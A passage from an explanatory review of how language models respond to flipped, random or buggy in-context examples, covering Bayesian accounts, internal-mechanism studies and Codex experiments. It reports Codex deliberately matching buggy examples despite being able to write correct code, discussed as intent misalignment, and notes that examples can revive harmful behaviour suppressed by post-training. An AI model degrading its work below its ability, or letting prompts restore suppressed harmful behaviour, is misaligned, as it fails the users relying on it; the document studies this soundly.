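Flipped examples don't always lower accuracy, either. When identifying duplicate questions, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 was right 40.6% of the time without examples, 71.6% with eight flipped examples and 78.4% with eight correct ones. As with random labels, what the examples show about other features of the task can help more than the wrong answers hurt. The effect of flipped labels is therefore best measured by comparing them with correct examples rather than with no examples.

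### Longer lists of examples

In nearly every row of the film-review table, scores were still falling at eight examples, the largest number tested. Wei and colleagues gave their models 32, so the two studies don't necessarily disagree. Models that seem unable to follow flipped labels may only need more examples.

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) gave much longer prompts to one of the same models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their task, taken from Agarwal and colleagues' (2024) work on prompts with very many examples, is to mark financial news as positive, neutral or negative after seeing examples in which these labels have exchanged meanings. With enough examples, Llama adopted the new meanings, at least on this dataset, whereas it scored around chance on film reviews after eight flipped examples.

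Llama needed substantially more examples to follow flipped labels than to take on a personality. In the personality tests, the examples were yes-or-no answers that expressed a trait such as narcissism, and the model usually began to answer in character well before the limit of 128 examples. Llama-3.1-70B needed only a few. This suggests that larger models may adopt an unusual pattern sooner, but the models were compared on personalities, not flipped labels.

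Models with only about a billion parameters also seem to learn something from flipped labels. Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, tested seven of them on 16 datasets with up to 32 examples. Some were transformers, the standard design for language models, which can use any earlier word directly. Others were partly or wholly state-space models, which carry forward a running summary of the text. All seven matched the flipped labels more often with examples than without, and the transformers improved most as the number of examples grew.

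That improvement doesn't by itself show that a model has learned the reversed rule. In a two-label task, a model that answers correctly 80% of the time without examples matches the flipped labels only 20% of the time. If the flipped examples reduce it to random guessing, its match rises to 50%, a gain of 30 percentage points, even though it hasn't learned the reversed rule. To show that it has learned the rule, the model must score above chance, not just above its starting score.

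More parameters and more examples do not guarantee that a model will follow flipped labels, either. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters, more than twice the size of the largest model in *Semantic Anchors*. The model had to read a series of movements, such as "take 8 steps left", and say whether they lead back to the starting point. The researchers swapped "yes" and "no" in the answers. Gemma performed very poorly with only in-context examples, and much better when they also fine-tuned it on flipped answers.

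This task is harder than recognising a favourable review because the model has to work out where the movements lead and then reverse the answer. The model also had to answer directly, whereas a reasoning model could do the two steps separately in its chain of thought and perhaps notice that the example answers were all reversed. None of these experiments tested flipped labels on a model that reasoned before answering, so they provide little evidence about what such a model would do.

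Kossen and colleagues found in experiments with Llama 2 that models can learn new pairings from examples, but they concluded that examples cannot fully overcome the label meanings learned in pretraining. The results with many examples suggest that the influence of those meanings can weaken enough for a model to change its answers, though it need not disappear. Among the models for which Wei and colleagues give a figure, text-davinci-002 followed flipped labels the most, yet even it seems to have kept to the ordinary meaning in about one case in six after 32 consistent examples.

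## A probability model of how examples compete with prior knowledge

Flipped labels override the ordinary meanings of "positive" and "negative" in some experiments but not others. A natural explanation is that a model's predictions depend on the relative strength of its prior knowledge and the evidence in the examples. We can express this idea mathematically with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities given new evidence.

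### Inferring a hidden task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that documents are coherent. In short biographies, a nationality usually follows a name and an occupation follows the nationality. A model predicts such a text better if it infers the kind of document early on, so training favours models that do this. The prompt "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was" also follows names with nationalities, though it isn't a normal biography, and GPT-3 continues it with "Polish".

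Xie and colleagues call the hidden kind of document a concept. The model doesn't know which concept applies, so its prediction is an average over all of them, weighted by how probable each one is given the prompt:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

As the examples accumulate, one concept gets nearly all the weight. Xie and colleagues prove that the model's answers then become as accurate as possible if it has learned the distribution of its training text exactly and the right concept is among those in the text. Each example must also carry enough information about the concept to outweigh the noise from unnatural jumps between examples, such as the jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". The inputs also carry information about the concept, which helps explain why examples with random labels are still useful.

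Small models trained on artificial text generated from five concepts became more accurate when prompts contained more examples or longer ones. In-context learning failed when the training text contained only one concept, or when prompts were built from concepts that the training text lacked. On this account, a model can therefore follow flipped labels only if its training text contained something like a reversed-label task, however rarely.

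### Seven flipped labels against a million to one

With only two candidate rules, Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds:

odds for the flipped rule after the examples = prior odds × P(labels | flipped rule) / P(labels | normal rule)

Invented numbers for the film review example show how the odds change. Before any examples, the odds are a million to one against the flipped rule. Whichever rule the author is following, 90% of the labels are correct under it and the rest are mistakes. A flipped label has a probability of 90% under the flipped rule and 10% under the normal one, so each flipped example multiplies the odds for the flipped rule by 9, and each correct example divides them by 9.

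| Flipped examples in a row | Odds for the flipped rule | Probability of the flipped rule | Probability that the next label is flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.0001% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.06 | 6% | 14% |
| 6 | 0.53 | 35% | 38% |
| 7 | 4.8 | 83% | 76% |
| 8 | 43 | 98% | 88% |

The first five examples have little visible effect, although each one counts as much as the seventh.

Suppose 3 of 16 labels are wrong. The correct labels outnumber the wrong ones by 10, so the examples favour the normal rule by 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, to one before the prior odds are included. The wrong labels look like accidental errors, and the simplest estimate of the author's error rate is 3/16, or about 19%. A prior that favours careful authors would make the estimate somewhat lower.

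Random labels usually leave the normal rule in place as well. The flipped rule would need at least 12 wrong labels out of 16 to win out, which happens by chance in about 4% of prompts in a two-label task. In this example, random labels would do little damage on average but a lot in a few prompts.

### How correct labels can hide a mirrored error rate

A base model predicts what the author will write next, including the author's mistakes. If it estimates that the author mislabels 19% of reviews, it should give "positive" a probability of about 81% for an enthusiastic review. But a model that always picks the most likely label would still answer "positive" every time, so it could score 100% against the correct labels even if its probabilities matched the author's error rate.

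This weakens the earlier argument that good accuracy after random labels counts against the competence reading. Even a model that estimated the author was wrong almost half the time would choose the right label if it slightly favoured the normal rule. The competence reading would explain why Kossen and colleagues found lower probabilities for the correct answer after random labels, but those probabilities would also fall if the model were less certain which rule applied.

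Code can reveal such an error rate because a program involves many decisions, and one mistake can make it fail its tests. Suppose a function requires ten independent decisions, such as whether a loop should include the last item, and the model gets each one wrong 2% of the time. The model then gets all ten right with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. If buggy examples raised the error rate on each decision to 10%, that probability would fall to 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

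These figures are illustrative rather than measured, and they assume that the model samples each option in proportion to its probability. If the model always chose the most likely option instead, the chance of a mistake would not show up in its code either, as long as the correct option remained the most likely at every step. Experiments are needed to determine whether buggy examples actually lower the pass rate.

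### Fitting the formula to real models

In logarithms, the multiplication becomes addition. The worked example starts at −13.8 (the natural logarithm of one in a million), and each flipped label adds 2.2. Bigelow and colleagues fitted a formula of this kind to real models:

log odds = *b* + γ*N*^(1−α)

*N* is the number of examples, *b* is the prior log odds, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α is a discount that makes later examples count for less. In the worked example α is 0, so there is no discount, as in exact Bayesian updating on independent examples. Bigelow and colleagues added the discount because earlier measurements had shown that the effect of examples grows more slowly than their number.

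The two rules are equally likely when the log odds reach zero, at

*N** = (−*b*/γ)^(1/(1−α))

With the numbers from the worked example, *N** is about 6.3, so it takes seven examples to outweigh the prior. If α were 0.5, *N** would be about 39.5, and it would take 40. A modest-looking discount can therefore explain why a model that barely responds to eight flipped labels follows flipped labels in a much longer prompt.

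The researchers also changed the prior odds directly by steering, or adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations. In the formula, this adds a constant to the log odds, regardless of the number of examples. They fitted the formula to results at some steering strengths and used it to predict the model's average behaviour at others. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the correlation between predicted and actual behaviour averaged 0.98 across five personality traits and was 0.96 for flipped sentiment labels.

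These fits are close, but the predictions were for new steering strengths within the same task, not for new tasks. Every example in the prompts also agreed with the target behaviour, so the formula is untested on mixtures such as 3 wrong labels in 16, where the wrong labels could be mistakes or could follow a rule.

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) fits a formula that keeps the prior probabilities and the per-example probabilities separate. The last column of the table above uses the simplest form of this formula. The full version also includes a number for how much a model learns from each example, since examples differ in length and informativeness.

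Instruction tuning made PaLM less likely to follow flipped labels. It may have lowered the prior odds of the flipped rule, or it may have made each example count for less. Arora and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on harmful behaviour that post-training is meant to suppress. Post-training had lowered the behaviour's prior probability but not how readily examples brought it back. Arora and colleagues did not test flipped labels, but if these work the same way, an instruction-tuned model would still switch to the flipped rule after seeing more examples. In the worked example, lowering the prior odds of the flipped rule by a factor of 81 would require only two more examples.

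A good fit doesn't prove that a model is Bayesian, however. Arora and colleagues compared their formula with three curves that have no Bayesian interpretation, using small models trained on artificial text. All four had an average error of about 3% when fitted to the whole range of examples. When they fitted each curve to only the first 5% of the points and predicted the rest, the Bayesian formula had an error of 4.9%, compared with 6.2 to 11.4% for the others. This is some evidence in its favour, though from simple artificial tasks.

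### Why larger models might be more sensitive to noise

None of this explains why larger models seem to follow flipped labels more readily. They could have weaker priors, or get more evidence from each example. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) proposes instead that larger models respond to more features of the input, including irrelevant ones, and so pick up more noise.

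They prove this for two very simplified models. The first is a single attention layer without the nonlinear steps of a real transformer. Each input is a list of numbers, and the correct label is a weighted sum of them, with new weights for each task. The model's size is the rank *r* of its attention matrix, which is the number of independent directions in the input that it can use. With perfect training, a small model uses only the directions in which inputs vary most.

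At test time, the researchers add random noise with variance σ² to the labels of *M* examples. Suppose that the correct label depends only on directions that the small model already uses. A larger model of rank *r′* then has an additional squared error of about

(*r′* − *r*)(*S* + σ²) / *M*

where *S* is the variance of the correct labels. With 16 examples and four extra directions, the additional error is a quarter of *S* + σ². More label noise widens the gap between the models, and more examples narrow it. The larger model does worse even with perfect labels, because by assumption its extra directions are useless. If some of them mattered, the small model would miss part of the signal, and the larger one could come out ahead.

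In the second model, the label depends on whether two hidden features agree. A transformer's size is its number of attention heads, the parts that gather information from earlier text. The smaller transformer covers only the features that matter most in training, while the larger one covers them all. With two important features out of eight, the smaller transformer lets in half as much noise, measured by average squared magnitude. This noise comes from irrelevant features of the inputs and not from wrong labels, which only the first model deals with.

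The theory describes scattered wrong labels better than a complete reversal of the labels. In the first model, reversing every label amounts to reversing the sign of every weight. Training draws the weights from a distribution centred on zero, so a task and its reverse are equally common and their prior odds are one to one. This model therefore has no ordinary meaning of "positive" for the examples to override. Random noise increases its errors, but it can learn a consistent flip like any other task.

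Shi and colleagues used flipped labels to test Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters on five datasets. The larger models lost more accuracy, as Wei and colleagues also found, but this doesn't show that noise was the reason. A more direct test, in which Shi and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence to film reviews, supports that explanation. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 concentrated its attention on the review, while the 70-billion-parameter version attended to both the review and the added sentence.

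Experiments with small but complete transformers complicate the link between model size and the effect of noise. *Exploring the Robustness of In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) trained models of three sizes on a similar weighted-sum task with 20 input numbers. When trained on clean labels, the largest model performed almost as well with random label noise as without it, up to a noise standard deviation of about 0.45. This is a small amount of noise, since the correct labels have a standard deviation of about 4.5.

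Adding noise to the training labels made the models more robust to heavy noise in the prompt, but the smaller models benefited less. Being larger can therefore help a model cope with noisy prompts if its training text contained enough noise. In Bayesian terms, such training teaches a model how reliable labels usually are, a value that the worked example fixed at 90%.

### Does the order of the examples matter?

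In the worked example, the order of the labels makes no difference because the same factors multiply to the same product, but order does affect real models. In Liu's tests, the effect of a single correct label depended on its position. Even the small models that Xie and colleagues trained on artificial text varied in accuracy by 10 to 40% when the same four examples came in a different order. Giving recent examples more weight, on the assumption that an author may change rules midway, could account for this, but that would be a different probability model and would need its own test.

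Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, derive a stricter test. Suppose a drug trial has results for 50 of its 100 patients. A model can predict the result for patient 51 directly, or it can first invent results for other patients and then predict this one. The invented results add no information, so if the model repeats the second method many times, its average prediction should equal the direct one. Statisticians call this the martingale property, and a Bayesian model must have it whenever the order of the data carries no information.

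Falck and colleagues gave models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the results of 50 biased or fair coin flips and had them generate more. When the models generated 25 flips, most stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian model, though GPT-4 was the main exception. When they generated 100, they fell outside that range more often. When the data were numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 deviated clearly, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 deviated on an invented task about symptoms and disease. The researchers conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian, but they note that their small artificial datasets differ from ordinary language tasks.

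Falck and colleagues recognise that long continuations are a demanding test because small errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of making an error at each step would make at least one in 63% of 100-step continuations. The tests on shorter continuations are therefore stronger evidence, and models failed some of those too.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that order effects rule out exact Bayesian prediction but measure how far models fall short of it. They compared two Qwen2.5 models with the ideal Bayesian predictor on random sequences made up of two or four different symbols. After 256 symbols, the models' loss was 0.011 to 0.039 bits per prediction higher than the ideal predictor's. Loss is lower when a predictor gives more probability to what actually happens. Giving a probability of 42% to an event with an even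 chance adds about 0.02 bits of loss on average.

The approximation was worse on a harder task. When Chlon and colleagues had the smaller model continue series of related numbers, its excess loss ranged from 0.13 to 0.67 bits and shrank as the series got longer. Neither task uses examples that contradict a symbol's ordinary meaning. The results make it reasonable to treat Bayes' rule as an approximation, but they don't show how accurate it is for flipped labels.

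### Does fixation refute the account?

Liu makes a different objection, based on the models' preference for nonsense labels over "dog". Liu argues that no coherent task produces a mixture of labels such as "foo", "bar" and "vex", so a Bayesian model should remain uncertain about the task and "dog" should become a likely answer again.

But a hypothesis such as "answers come from this list" would predict the preference for nonsense words. Forms, code tables and multiple-choice tests limit answers to a short list, often of arbitrary symbols, so a model trained on such text has good reason to consider this hypothesis. The prompts also supported it, because their eight examples used only five nonsense words, so three labels repeated an earlier one. Those repeats would be very unlikely if the author were choosing nonsense words freely. Xie and colleagues had suggested that a model might handle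 some unfamiliar tasks by combining familiar content with general operations such as copying, but they did not demonstrate this.

With eight "cat" labels, the correct answer "dog" can be detected in the network's middle layers before later layers replace it. Liu's other argument is that no Bayesian calculation would find the right answer and then discard it. But an intermediate correct answer is compatible with Bayesian inference, because Bayes' rule determines only the final probabilities, not the steps that lead to them. For example, to follow the flipped rule for film reviews, a model must first work out that a review is favourable and then answer "negative". Liu's own discussion of earlier work also accepts that eight identical labels are strong evidence for a task whose answer is always the same.

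The list hypothesis saves the account but makes it less convincing, because adding hypotheses afterwards can make it fit almost any result. A strict version of the hypothesis also fails Liu's four-animal test, in which two models often gave an unlisted answer. To explain those answers, the account would have to give some probability to a rival hypothesis, such as "name the animal". To test that explanation, researchers would need to estimate the prior odds of the two hypotheses from one set of prompts and use them to predict the answers to another.

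## Where wrong labels take effect inside the network

Researchers have to look inside the network to find where in the calculation a wrong label changes the answer, because a probability model doesn't specify this.

A transformer processes a prompt through a stack of layers, 28 of them in GPT-J. For each word of the prompt, the network holds a long list of numbers called the hidden state, and every layer adds to it through two kinds of component. An attention head brings in information from earlier words, and "attends" most to the words it takes the most information from. An MLP, a small network within the layer, transforms the information already present at a single word. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final word's hidden state by a matrix to get a score for every word in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities.

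The logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, performs this last step early:

scores after layer ℓ = *W* · LayerNorm(*h*_ℓ)

Here *h*_ℓ is the hidden state after layer ℓ, LayerNorm is a rescaling, and *W* is the matrix the model itself uses at the end. The lens gives a kind of provisional answer without extra training. In the film review prompt, for example, it might show "positive" ahead of "negative" after layer 10, with 18 layers still to run.

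### The critical layer

Halawi and colleagues applied the logit lens to 11 models with 410 million to 20 billion parameters, after correct examples and after examples with shifted labels. In the early layers, accuracy was similar in both conditions. Beyond a depth they call the critical layer, accuracy kept rising after correct examples but fell after wrong ones. This split came between layers 13 and 14 in GPT-J on all but two datasets, and somewhere between layers 13 and 17 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

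When the labels were wrong, the later layers reduced accuracy. On all but one dataset, GPT-J was more accurate when stopped after layer 16 than when run in full. The other ten models, including three instruction-tuned ones, also did better when stopped early. Halawi and colleagues call this effect "overthinking", but the term doesn't refer to the written reasoning of a reasoning model.

The pattern has exceptions. On one set of film reviews, accuracy rose and then fell with only 10 of 15 prompt formats. Late layers also sometimes lowered accuracy when the examples were correct, so wrong labels can't be the cause of every drop in the late layers.

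### Switching off the late layers

To find out which components do the harm, Halawi and colleagues set the output of the late attention heads, the late MLPs or both to zero. "Late" means after layer 16 in GPT-J, 30 in GPT-2 XL and 32 in GPT-NeoX. These are the average accuracies over 14 datasets:

| Model | Example labels | Full model | Late heads off | Late MLPs off | Both off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
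| GPT-2 XL | Shifted | 42.0% | 46.1% | 42.9% | 44.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | Correct | 54.2% | 54.1% | 52.5% | 53.7% |
| GPT-J | Shifted | 37.4% | 47.6% | 38.0% | 47.7% |
| GPT-J | Correct | 65.5% | 64.5% | 65.8% | 64.0% |
| GPT-NeoX | Shifted | 45.2% | 44.4% | 44.8% | 46.1% |
| GPT-NeoX | Correct | 61.7% | 60.9% | 56.8% | 62.2% |

In GPT-J, switching off the late heads raised accuracy after wrong labels by 10 points and lowered it after correct labels by about one point. Switching off the late MLPs made almost no difference. Much of the accuracy loss from wrong labels therefore depends on information that late heads bring in from the examples. But switching off these heads only reduced the accuracy gap between correct and shifted labels from 28 points to 17, so more than half of the gap must have another cause, perhaps in the few layers between the critical layer and layer 16.

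GPT-NeoX doesn't fit this account well. None of the three interventions changed its accuracy after shifted labels by more than a point, and the standard errors are about 1.5 points. The test therefore doesn't show where wrong labels take effect in this model.

### Five heads that pass on wrong labels

Halawi and colleagues then looked for individual heads in GPT-J, using a toy task in which the model sorts words into plants, sports and animals. Suppose the examples label "tomato", "garlic" and "kale" as "sport", and the new word is "beet". A head that attends to the labels of the other vegetables will bring in "sport". They scored each head by

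score = attention to labels of same-class examples − average attention to labels of each other class

and switched off the five highest-scoring heads, about 1% of the total. Over the 14 real datasets, this closed the gap between correct and shifted labels by 38.9% on average, and lowered accuracy after correct examples by 1.3 points. Switching off five random heads barely helped. The benefit was smaller, at 15.1%, when half the labels were correct.

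Heads chosen on a toy task also matter for film reviews and news articles. Halawi and colleagues also applied the logit lens to these heads' outputs and found that the heads raised the score of the wrong label well above that of the right one, while random sets of five heads favoured neither label.

Halawi and colleagues named these components "false induction heads", after the induction heads that Olsson and colleagues had linked to copying. The score measures only whether a head attends to examples of the same class. Despite the name, it doesn't test whether the head responds to falsehood. A head that copies the wrong label "sport" from "garlic" to "beet" would presumably copy "vegetable" just as well if garlic were labeled correctly. This is the looser kind of copying that Olsson and colleagues described. Halawi and colleagues suggest that the heads sit in late layers because the network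 works out only there whether an example is correct, but the results require only that the network has worked out that garlic and beet belong to the same class.

Halawi and colleagues also replaced "positive" and "negative" with "A" and "B" and again swapped the labels. On film reviews, stopping early gave better than chance accuracy with the ordinary words but not with the letters. This suggests that the correct provisional answer in the middle layers comes from prior knowledge of what "positive" and "negative" mean. That is a simpler conclusion than the one Halawi and colleagues draw, which is that the truth of the labels matters and the model isn't simply learning a new code. But "A" has no correct meaning apart from the one the examples give it, so swapping the letters just creates another arbitrary code.

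### Swapping activations between prompts

The logit lens shows what information someone could recover from a layer, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* stresses that the model may not use it. Activation patching tests more directly what the model uses. Researchers run the model on two prompts and insert some of the internal activations from one run into the other. If the answer changes, the inserted activations affect it.

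Liu used this method to study why models almost never answer "dog" when all eight examples say "cat". In Pythia-1B, which has 16 layers, Liu took the attention outputs of layers 7, 10 and 11 from a prompt with balanced labels and inserted them into the all-"cat" prompt. The probability of "dog" rose from 4.8% to 43.1%, close to its 44.3% in the balanced prompt. The choice of layers mattered. These three ranked second among the 560 possible sets of three, and the average set recovered only 18% of the difference between the two prompts.

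Four of the model's 128 heads were enough to recover 87.6%. When Liu switched off the heads that pushed hardest towards "cat", however, the probability of "dog" stayed near zero and accuracy on balanced prompts fell. Other heads apparently do the same job when these are switched off. Removing a few heads helped GPT-J with shifted labels, but it does not work in every case. The inserted activations also came from a prompt with "dog" among its labels, so they may have supplied the answer rather than restored one the model had suppressed.

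Liu used the logit lens to look for evidence of a suppressed answer. In Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, "dog" ranked above "cat" in nearly 100% of cases at layers 9 to 11, even when every example was labeled "cat". By layer 14, "dog" ranked higher in 0% of cases. Liu concludes that the model first computes the right answer and then overwrites it.

That is plausible, but this measurement is weaker evidence than it seems. All the test items described dogs, so middle layers that favoured "dog" over "cat" for any input would also score 100%. The score also fell to 49% with balanced labels, so the later layers lost the answer about half the time even without one-sided examples. The first objection applies less to Halawi and colleagues' measurements, because calibrated accuracy corrects for such a preference.

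### A provisional answer is not a verdict on the examples

If GPT-J's middle layers favour the correct label and its final layer doesn't, the model still computes the information needed to separate good reviews from bad ones, despite the wrong examples. This counts against the idea that wrong examples disrupt the model's processing from the start.

Finding a correct provisional answer inside the network doesn't help much in choosing between the readings of a mistake, because all of them are compatible with it. The convention and competence readings both assume that the model can do the task, and copying from similar examples requires the network to recognise which examples are similar. None of these readings requires the network to represent the examples as mistaken.

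The term "provisional answer" also overstates what the lens shows, because the lens accuracies compare only the label words with one another. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) also tracked the scores of other words. The correct label scored higher than the incorrect ones after only a few layers, but unrelated words scored higher than all the labels until much later. A model that stopped at such an early layer and could choose any word would probably not choose a label. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide to these methods for non-experts, points out that the lens can also miss information that later layers rely on.

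Even a clear internal signal may be hard to use. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) describes a medical test in which the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 missed 79 of 144 hazards. The study found near-perfect internal representations of the hazards, but methods that intervened on the network's internals could not correct the errors.

### Which labels, and which label goes where

Yang and colleagues studied six larger models, with 3 to 34 billion parameters. They used two scores to separate heads that promote the whole set of labels from heads that favour the correct label over the others. The first score is the size of the part of a head's output that points towards any of the label words. The second is the margin the head gives the correct label, relative to that size.

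Most of the detailed results come from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Switching off the 3% of attention heads that most promoted the label set reduced the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Switching off the heads that favoured the correct label reduced accuracy by about 30%, but most answers were still valid labels. The network thus seems to handle the list of possible answers and the pairing of inputs with labels partly in separate places, which fits the behaviour seen with random labels.

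With flipped labels, switching off the pairing heads raised accuracy on average in all six models. Switching off the label-set heads drove it close to zero, as it had with correct labels. The increase may reflect guessing rather than a return to the correct answer. Removing the pairing heads after correct examples had pushed the models towards guessing, which would raise accuracy if it was below chance. GPT-J's improvement without its late heads is easier to interpret, since removing them hardly affected its accuracy after correct examples.

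Yang and colleagues also found that induction heads overlap mainly with the label-set heads, and suggested that this explains why earlier studies disagreed about whether induction heads help or mislead. But they counted any head that attends to the example labels as an induction head, whereas Halawi and colleagues selected heads that attend to labels of the same class, so the two groups may contain different heads. Model size also limits the conclusions, since 34 billion parameters is well below the current frontier. The experiments measured immediate answers, so they don't show what happens when a model reasons first.

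### Wrong sums and useful heads

Copying can't explain every response to false examples. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave models sums whose answers were all one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, then asked for 3 + 3. In their main behavioural test, the answer that fitted the pattern never appeared among the examples, so a model had to calculate it. All six models, which had 7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to add the extra one to some extent, and the best were nearly perfect after eight examples.

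Ye and colleagues traced the calculation in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 with a refined form of activation patching that follows particular connections between components. The logit lens suggests that the model does ordinary addition first, since its scores after examples with correct sums and after examples with incorrect sums separate clearly only after layer 25 of 42. Six late attention heads then carry the "add one" rule from the examples to the new sum. When Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of these heads with their outputs after examples with correct sums, the model got every sum right, whereas 86% of its answers had previously been one too high.

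The rule is spread over several heads. Given a digit *x*, one head mainly promotes *x* + 1, another promotes all digits above *x*, and a third suppresses *x* itself. Ye and colleagues added the outputs of nine such heads to the model's hidden state on a prompt whose only task was to repeat a digit. The combined outputs shifted the model's scores towards the next digit up.

This circuit is the closest evidence that a network detects wrong examples. Ye and colleagues propose that, at the "=" in 1 + 1 = 3, the model is already prepared to produce 2, and that another group of heads detects the mismatch when 3 appears. Their patching experiments show that these heads matter and where they attend, but what their signal represents remains a hypothesis. Even if the hypothesis is right, the signal represents "one more than expected", and nothing in the circuit marks that difference as an error to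 avoid. The model applies the difference to the next sum, as the convention reading predicts.

The same six heads contribute to tasks in which the unexpected answers are correct, such as a cipher that replaces each letter with the one two places later, or addition in base 8, where 25 + 16 = 43 is true though it looks wrong in base 10. Without the heads, Gemma 2 gave the base-10 answer every time. With them it did somewhat better, but it still left both digits of the base-10 answer unchanged in 68% of the sums where both needed adjusting. It seems to have learned something like "sometimes add two" instead of the rules of base 8. Ye and colleagues therefore warn against switching off such heads to make a model more truthful, because the model could also lose the ability to follow unfamiliar but valid rules.

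## Bugs in example functions and unfinished code

Users rarely want buggy code, so a model that writes worse code after seeing bugs is probably not following a convention, which makes the competence reading a plausible explanation. The location of the bug determines whether an experiment can test that reading.

Bugs in a model's code can arise in several ways, but only prompts with buggy examples of other functions test the competence reading cleanly. Suppose a programmer wants a model to write a function that finds the largest number in a list, and the file already contains finished but buggy functions for other jobs, such as counting words. These bugs don't prevent the model from writing the new function correctly, so if they lower its pass rate, it is writing worse code than it could. If the programmer has instead written the first half of the new function with a mistake in it, and the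 model can only add lines at the end, even an expert in its place might be unable to make the function work. The model may also write a bug that it saw in training when the prompt contains none, but then the prompt shows no low standard for it to match.

### Three buggy functions before a new one

OpenAI's researchers ran this test on Codex in 2021. They used HumanEval, a set of Python problems that each have a function name, a written description of what the function should do, and tests. For 30 of the problems, they wrote a solution with a subtle bug. One of these solutions sorts the letters of a whole text instead of the letters within each word. Each prompt ended with a new problem, preceded by three examples with correct solutions, three with buggy solutions, or no examples. The researchers tested Codex models of several sizes on 158 problems and never included the new problem among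 the examples.

Codex had a lower pass rate after buggy examples than after correct ones, and an instruction to write correct code helped only a little. The two kinds of prompt had the same format, so the difference presumably came from the bugs. Codex also did significantly worse with no examples than with correct ones. This fits the idea that Codex matches the skill level shown in its prompt, if it writes like an average programmer when it has no examples. But correct examples may also have helped by showing the layout.

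The gap between correct and buggy examples grew with model size. The competence reading would explain this, since a larger model should be better at learning that buggy code tends to precede more buggy code. But the gap would also grow if every model lost the same share of its successes. If buggy examples cut every model's pass rate by a third, a model that passes 6% of the time would lose 2 percentage points and one that passes 30% of the time would lose 10. The growing gap therefore shows that size alone didn't remove the problem, but not that larger models were more sensitive to bugs.

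The researchers also considered a simpler explanation, that the model does worse on buggy prompts because they are unlike anything in its training data. They thought this was unlikely to matter much, because the training data came from GitHub, where plenty of the code is poor. They had also chosen bugs that should be common there, such as off-by-one errors and single-character typos in code that still runs.

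This is a reasonable answer, but not every bug fits the description. One of the three buggy functions in the paper's sample prompt ends with `return x if is_prime(x)`. Python requires an `else` in such an expression, so the function wouldn't run. A better control would be examples that are just as odd but correct. If those left the pass rate unchanged, unfamiliarity could not be the cause. Knowing what errors Codex made would also help, but the published results give only pass rates. If the competence reading is right, Codex should make mistakes of every kind, whereas a model that imitated its examples more narrowly would mostly repeat the kinds of bug they contain.

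### The dispute over "misalignment"

OpenAI's researchers described the result as misalignment. They define a model as intent misaligned if it outputs B when the user would prefer A, although it can output A and can tell when the user wants A and when the user wants B. Here, A is correct code and B is buggy code. The higher pass rate after correct examples shows that Codex could write better code. The evidence that it could tell what the user wanted is weaker, because the researchers assumed that they could easily fine-tune Codex to detect an instruction to write correct code but didn't report doing so.

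Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher writing in a personal capacity, praised the experiment in the Alignment Newsletter. He thought it captured what he expects of dangerously misaligned systems, which will "know" how to do what people want but won't be "motivated" to do it. A commenter on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, objected that this language treats the model as an agent with goals. The commenter considered a model like GPT-3 closer to a simulator of whatever process produced the text, and argued that because training rewards the most probable continuation, following buggy code with buggy code is the intended behaviour.

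Shah replied that he had not attributed any goal to Codex, only a lack of motivation to help. He also didn't care what a system was trained for, only whether it solved his problem. He compared Codex to an agent that exploits a badly designed reward, which people call misaligned even though it is also doing what its training rewarded. The commenter accepted the comparison but felt Codex was different because anyone who understood its training would expect the result. Shah answered that a failure can be obvious and still be misalignment.

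Shah has the stronger argument about the definition, which refers to capabilities and the user's wishes, not to goals. But Shah and the commenter hardly disagreed about what Codex does, and the commenter's description is essentially the competence reading. The commenter also thought it was an advantage for a model to have no motivation of its own, because users can redirect it just by changing the prompt. The Codex results partly support this. Correct examples improved the code considerably more than an instruction did.

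### Copied lines

Jones and Steinhardt (2022), in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, found that models can also copy from a wrong function. They tested a later version of Codex and Salesforce's 6-billion-parameter CodeGen. Before each HumanEval problem, they placed a different, randomly chosen problem whose "solution" was a single useless line. Without this extra function, Codex solved 32.9% of the problems and CodeGen 25.6%.

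| Line in the unrelated function | Codex: problems solved | Codex: answers with the line | CodeGen: problems solved | CodeGen: answers with the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `raise NotImplementedError` | 2.4% | 91.7% | 1.5% | 79.3% |
| `pass` | 3.0% | 92.7% | 2.1% | 78.7% |
| `assert False` | 3.3% | 92.7% | 4.2% | 72.6% |
| `return False` | 4.9% | 65.6% | 3.6% | 64.6% |
| `print("Hello world!")` | 10.6% | 62.2% | 11.0% | 58.2% |

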